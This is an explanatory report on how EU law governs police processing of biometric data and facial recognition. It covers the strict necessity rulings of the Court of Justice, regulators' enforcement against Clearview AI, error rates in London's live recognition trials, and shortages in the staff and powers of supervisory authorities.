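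### What "strictly necessary" means

The LED sets a higher common minimum for some data than for others. For ordinary data, such as a witness's address, police need a legal basis that specifies the aim, the data and the purpose. Article 10 sets stricter rules for data on matters such as health, religion or ethnicity, and for biometric data that police use to identify somebody. Police may process these data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards for the person, and on one of three grounds: a law authorises it, somebody's vital interests are at stake, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

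The last ground does not permit face searches of social media. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national data protection authorities, considers that someone who posts a photograph has not published the biometric template that software can extract from it.

The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in a Bulgarian case, C-205/21, in January 2023. Police wanted to photograph and fingerprint a person accused of taking part in a VAT fraud, and to take a DNA sample. The accused refused. Bulgarian law required police to register everybody accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes, whatever the offence. The judges held that Article 10 forbids such systematic collection unless police have to show two things in each case:

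1. They need the data for a specific purpose.
2. Less intrusive measures would not achieve it.

Police should consider how serious the suspected offence is, its circumstances, any links to other cases and the person's record. In a VAT case, the evidence is mostly documents such as tax returns, and a DNA sample rarely helps to identify who signed them.

The Bulgarian court then asked whether it could assess necessity itself, since the police had not. In November 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could not. Police must assess necessity before they collect the data, and courts then review that assessment. Otherwise police could collect the data first and leave a judge to find the reasons.

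The other Bulgarian case, C-118/22, concerned data storage. A man with a suspended sentence for giving false evidence had completed his legal rehabilitation and asked the police to remove him from their register. Under Bulgarian law, the police would keep his photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile until his death. In January 2024 the Court held that police must regularly review whether they still need such data, and that people must be able to have the data erased when the police no longer need them.

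Both rulings affect facial recognition, because officers search police photograph registers to match a face. A register that includes everyone accused of tax fraud and keeps their photographs for life puts more innocent people into each comparison.

France lost a similar case in March 2026. The case concerned a protester who was arrested in 2020 and refused to give fingerprints and a photograph. A court acquitted the protester of joining an undeclared demonstration, but prosecutors continued the case over the refusal, which is a separate offence in France. EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* adds that the police file involved, known as TAJ, is also the basis for facial recognition. The Court of Justice ruled that police must examine necessity in each individual case, and that a state may punish a refusal only if the request was lawful, according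 to heise online's *ECJ ruling*. The second point gives defendants a practical remedy because they can raise it without first suing the police.

### Why copying Article 10 is not enough

Copying the wording of Article 10 into national law does not by itself give police a legal basis for processing biometric data. The article allows this processing where a law authorises it, so a national provision that only repeats the wording refers to a law that does not exist. Citizens also cannot learn from it who may search for a face, in which database or for which crimes.

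The EDPB wants each country to provide a legal basis for any police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. Verfassungsblog reports that the EDPB has said merely copying EU rules into national law lacks the necessary precision and foreseeability. In December 2024, Verfassungsblog named Italy and the Netherlands as states that had done little more than copy the rules. Italy has since written specific rules for live searches.

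Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, compared Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. All five had accurately copied the wording of Article 10, including the strict necessity requirement, but police practice generally did not meet the standards in the Court's case law. None had a sufficiently detailed legal basis for analysing large data sets. Bulgaria had still not brought its law into line by May 2026, more than three years after the first judgment against it. EDRi, which campaigns against police surveillance, commissioned the study, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024. The findings on police practice depend on what secretive authorities were willing to reveal, so they are harder to check than the finding about Bulgaria, which can easily be compared with the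 statute.

The national authorities themselves described gaps to the Commission. EDPB (2026) summarises their answers for January 2022 to August 2025.

| State | Problem that a data protection authority reported |
|---|---|
| Belgium | When people ask what police hold on them, the authority may reply only that it has made the necessary checks. In 2025 a Brussels court held that only parliament could change this |
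| Czechia | National law does not set strict enough conditions for biometric data |
| Italy | Parliament widened the possible legal bases in 2021 to include general administrative acts. Rules on storage periods and access rights are missing |
| Netherlands | The law sorts police data into overlapping categories, with more than 15 subcategories |
| Poland | The authority has no power to fine or reprimand under the LED, and people cannot exercise their rights through it |
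| Spain | The Basque authority wants clearer rules on police video and biometric data |

Nineteen of the 27 national replies mentioned no significant problem, but the question excluded problems that authorities had already reported in the previous review.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission published its first evaluation of the LED in July 2022. Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes impact of Data Protection Law Enforcement Directive* reports that the Commission praised "a harmonised and high level of protection" for people in criminal proceedings but regretted that national laws were uneven. The Commission planned a second evaluation for May 2026.

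The Commission's one big success in court was against Spain, which had passed no law to implement the directive, a failure that is easy to prove. In April 2022 the Commission also sent formal letters, the first step in an infringement case, to four states whose laws it considered defective. It said that Germany had not applied the directive properly to its federal police, that Finland and Sweden denied some people an effective remedy in court, and that Greece had got several provisions wrong.

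The letters may have had some effect. The EDPB reports that Finland has since given people the right to go to an administrative court if the authority does not deal with their complaint within three months. In Germany, the new federal police law was meant partly to implement the LED and improve the protection of police data, but the bill also included live facial recognition.

The Commission has been slower to act on how police behave. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues call for proceedings against Bulgaria, where the Court's rulings already supply the legal argument. All the main rulings on police biometrics came about because someone refused to cooperate or asked for deletion, and a national judge referred the case. An equally unlawful practice can continue in a state where nobody objects or judges do not refer cases.

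### One company and many authorities

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from websites without asking anyone and turned the faces into templates. When a police officer uploads a picture, the service returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. The company did this to people everywhere in Europe, so differences between regulators' decisions come from the regulators themselves, which makes the case a rare chance to compare them.

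| Date | Authority | Finding or order | Fine | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Hamburg | Delete one complainant's template | None | – |
| February 2022 | Italy | No legal basis. Stop collecting and delete | €20 million | None |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | Unlawful collection. Stop and delete | £7.5 million | None. The company appealed |
| July 2022 | Greece | Unlawful collection. Stop and delete | €20 million | None |
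| October 2022 | France | Unlawful collection. Stop and delete | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | None |
| May 2023 | Austria | Unlawful collection. Delete one complainant's data | None | – |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Illegal database. Stop the violations | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying | None |

The authorities agreed almost completely on the law but not on penalties, which ranged from nothing in Austria to €30.5 million in the Netherlands. Four EU states fined Clearview a total of about €96 million. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group that helped bring the complaints, said Clearview had ignored the EU fines. The company contested only the British one. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023 because it found that British law did not apply to Clearview's work for foreign police, but a higher tribunal reversed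 most of this reasoning in October 2025.

There are several reasons why the fines failed:

- **No assets within reach.** Clearview has no office in the EU, so authorities have nothing to seize, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign regulators.
- **No lead authority.** The GDPR normally puts one authority in charge of a company's cross-border processing, in the country of its main EU office. Without such an office, each authority had to investigate separately and could order deletion only for people in its own country.
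- **No EU market to lose.** The company earns its money mainly from American police and government agencies. A threat to exclude it from the EU has little force.
- **Unidentified faces.** A photograph does not show where somebody lives, so the company cannot easily remove everybody in France and keep everybody else. It has used this difficulty as an argument against deletion, though it also shows how indiscriminate the collection is.

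The US state of Illinois achieved more against Clearview than the European authorities did. Campaigners sued the company under the state's biometric data law, and in a 2022 settlement it agreed to stop giving most private businesses anywhere in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a court approved another settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company. Illinois had a stricter law than its neighbours, and American courts could enforce it against Clearview, so the law also protected people in other states. This supports national variation, but only where the country that chooses a stricter rule can enforce it.

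The AI Act's ban on building face databases through indiscriminate scraping has applied since February 2025. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) names Clearview as the notorious example. The ban settles any doubt about legality and raises the maximum fine, but it does not give European authorities a way to collect fines from the company. The Dutch authority has therefore looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against its managers in Austria in October 2025. The threat of arrest could matter to executives who want to visit Europe.

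### Police who used the service

Fines work better against a police force that buys or borrows such a service. Swedish police officers had used Clearview several times, some of them without permission from their superiors. In February 2021 the Swedish privacy authority fined the police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) for processing biometric data unlawfully and not assessing the impact beforehand. It also ordered them to train their staff, notify the people whose pictures officers had uploaded, and try to have Clearview delete those pictures. The police appealed and lost.

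In Finland, investigators tried the service in early 2020 to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse. The data protection ombudsman's office reprimanded the police in September 2021 and told them to inform the people affected where possible. It could not fine them because Finnish law exempts public authorities from data protection fines.

Both countries applied the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) to similar facts, but the LED leaves penalties to national law, so one police force was fined and the other was reprimanded. Both forces stopped the face searches, which suggests that an order to a domestic authority matters more than the size of the fine. Poland's authority has no power to fine or reprimand.

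The Swedish decision is also relevant to Germany's plans. If police searched PimEyes or a similar service, they would upload a suspect's face to a company that had collected its photographs without consent. Regulators have little power over the company, so they would have to act against the police.

### How many faces police search for

Police search stored photographs far more often than they scan crowds. The available national counts differ in year and method, and all come from the authorities that run the searches.

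| Country | Searches | Who counted | Searches a year per 100,000 residents | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2021 | About 615,000 | Police and gendarmerie, for a Senate inquiry | About 900 | How many searches found the right person |
| Germany, 2021 | About 90,000 | Federal Criminal Police Office | About 110 | Searches outside the central police database |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | More than 25,000 a month | Home Office, the interior ministry | About 430 | Searches of other image collections |

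French police run about eight times as many face searches per resident as German police, according to these figures. The gap probably reflects working methods as well as law. Ordinary French officers can search the TAJ file during an investigation, while in Germany trained examiners compare the results. The totals also depend on what each force counts. If one force counts attempts and another counts cases, ten attempts with one blurred picture in a single case add ten to the first total and one to the second.

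German police identified about 5,000 people through their 90,000 searches, or one for every 18 searches. Many searches fail because the person has never been in the database and the examiner correctly rejects every candidate, so this ratio is not an error rate. A force could raise its success rate just by not searching with poor pictures.

The number of countries that use the technology is just as hard to establish. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* reports uses in most EU countries, but counts those by public authorities and companies as well as police. FRA's *Publications and Data*, a list of the agency's reports with summaries, says that police in a growing number of member states use remote identification or are considering it.

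### One trial, two error rates

The reported accuracy of London's early trials depended heavily on the denominator. The Metropolitan Police said its system wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000. University of Essex researchers, who observed six trials in 2018 and 2019, could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, or 19%, which is the figure EDRi cites. Both figures can be true, because the police divided errors by everyone who walked past, while the researchers looked only at the alerts. The police figure measures a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, and the Essex figure measures how reliable an alert is.

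| | Cardiff, football final, June 2017 | London, six trials, 2018–2019 | London, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | South Wales Police | University of Essex researchers | Metropolitan Police |
| Alerts | 2,470 | 42 | 2,077 |
| Alerts that proved right | 173 | 8 | 2,067 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7% | 19% | 99.5% |

The improvement is large, and newer software, better cameras and a higher threshold all contributed. In the last period the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments and made 962 arrests, or about 3,300 scans for each arrest. People who walked past more than once were counted each time.

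London's ten false alerts in 3.1 million scans amount to one in about 315,000. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, give a laboratory rate of one false acceptance in 10,000 for leading algorithms in crowded, uncontrolled scenes. At that rate London would have had about 315 false alerts. Both figures may be right, but nobody can predict one city's errors from another's, or from a laboratory test, without knowing the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

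Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the London cameras without an alert. In a 2023 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the software missed about one in ten of the people it should have found, at a somewhat lower threshold than the police later used. Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and they shouldn't be compared with the city's whole population because police choose where to put the cameras. But the 2023 test also found more false alerts for Black people when the threshold was low.

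Racial disparities are a clearer problem in searches of stored photographs. The laboratory tested the software British police used for these searches and found that, at one setting, it gave a false result in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders raised the match threshold to reduce the difference. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they had lost leads, and police leaders lowered the threshold again. No law settled which threshold they should use. A false lead from a stored photograph may sit in a case file for months, whereas a live alert sends an officer to look at the person.

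There is little evidence on live face recognition in EU states beyond the Südkreuz trial in Berlin. Belgium's federal police tried it at Brussels airport in 2017 and largely gave up because of false alerts. In 2019 the country's police oversight body stopped what was left because the project had no legal basis. No EU government is known to publish running totals of faces scanned, alerts and errors the way London's police do.

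Independent testing would help separate the quality of the software from the way police use it. The US government runs such tests, but the EU has none on that scale. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, argued for stronger independent evaluation in *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* (2026).

### The United Kingdom outside the AI Act

The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it shares part of the EU's law. Parliament wrote the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) into the Data Protection Act 2018 while the country was still a member, and kept most of these rules after Brexit. British police must still show that processing biometric data to identify people is strictly necessary. They are not subject to the AI Act's list of offences or its requirements for judicial permits and reports.

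For years, police forces in England and Wales relied on general policing powers and internal policies to use live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court did not prohibit the technology, and forces wrote more precise policies and expanded its use. A senior officer can approve a deployment without asking a judge, and a watchlist can include people wanted for offences that Annex II of the AI Act leaves out, such as ordinary theft.

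Much of London's scanning would thus be illegal in Sweden, although both countries apply nearly the same test of strict necessity. The Law Enforcement Directive's general wording has restricted very little live scanning in Britain, and most of the legal difference comes from the AI Act's specific conditions. But the comparison cannot show how many faces Swedish police would scan without the AI Act, because Britain has a longer history of public cameras and larger police budgets for this technology.

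British police also contain risk better than their EU counterparts in one respect, because outsiders can use London's figures to check and debate the results.

Rules also vary within Britain. Scotland has its own police law and a biometrics commissioner, who thinks a CCTV framework from 2011 is no longer adequate for live recognition and AI analysis, as Liang (2026) reports in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*. In October 2026, the Home Office issued rules for immigration officers on watchlists, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds, as McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. The government announced a law on facial recognition on 4 November 2026, after a public consultation that began in December 2025. Britain has thus let the use of facial recognition grow before legislating,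 whereas Article 5 requires EU states to legislate first.

### Who supervises police AI, and with what

The AI Act gives supervision of police biometric systems to national data protection authorities, or to bodies that meet the same standards of independence. Legislators chose the data protection authorities because they already supervise police under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). The authorities' existing resource shortages therefore also affect supervision under the AI Act.

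| Shortage that authorities reported for their work under the LED | Number of authorities |
|---|---|
| Information technology, mostly too few IT staff | 14 |
| Knowledge of the technologies that police use | 8 |
| Knowledge of how police work in practice | 5 |
| Knowledge of international police cooperation | 4 |

These figures come from the EDPB and cover 27 member states. The authorities assessed themselves, and an authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to report a shortage. One said it could not keep up with all the technologies that several police forces were testing or using. But none had asked for help from the EDPB's pool of experts, and 26 said they had not needed it. Language and unfamiliarity with national criminal law may explain some of this, since an outside biometrics expert cannot easily inspect a Polish police file.

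FRA reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *The Law Enforcement Directive* (FRA, 2026) covers all member states and finds difficulties in understanding the rules, in the role and resources of police forces' own data protection officers, and in supervision. *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (FRA, 2026) adds that police, prosecutors and the authorities all need clearer guidance and training.

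Sweden's government proposed an extra SEK 1 million for the privacy authority, partly for supervising police AI, according to MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026). That would pay for about one specialist and is less than half of the fine the authority imposed on the police over Clearview. The authority will receive a report of every live search but may have almost nobody to examine these reports.

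Supervision depends on legal powers as much as on staff. In 2018 Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered the police to delete a database of face templates that they had made from videos of the G20 protests. A court overturned the order in 2019, holding that the commissioner had exceeded his powers under the city's law. The police deleted the templates in 2020 because they no longer needed them. The EDPB reports that a 2022 amendment in Spain moved the power to punish some breaches from the data protection authorities to officials in the executive. A government can thus weaken supervision without changing the rules on police data.

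FRA's report on remote identification, published on 30 September 2026, draws on interviews, observation of police work and a public survey. It recommends that states define purposes, establish independent oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights before police start using the technology. It also calls for limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies, which Hungary's law lacked. FRA had warned in its December 2025 report on high-risk AI that the AI Act's broad definitions could let systems escape its requirements. Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that the research included law enforcement. If a supplier or police force decides that a tool is not high-risk, a supervisor can challenge that decision only after finding out about the tool.

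The boundary between EU law and national security is the hardest to supervise. The Commission asked the authorities whether they had ever questioned a decision by police or another law enforcement body that some processing fell outside EU law, for example because it served national security. The EDPB reports that 23 had not, and one described doing so when the state was changing a database. Police may rarely rely on this ground, or the authorities may not learn when they do. An authority that lacks IT staff is unlikely to find out by itself.
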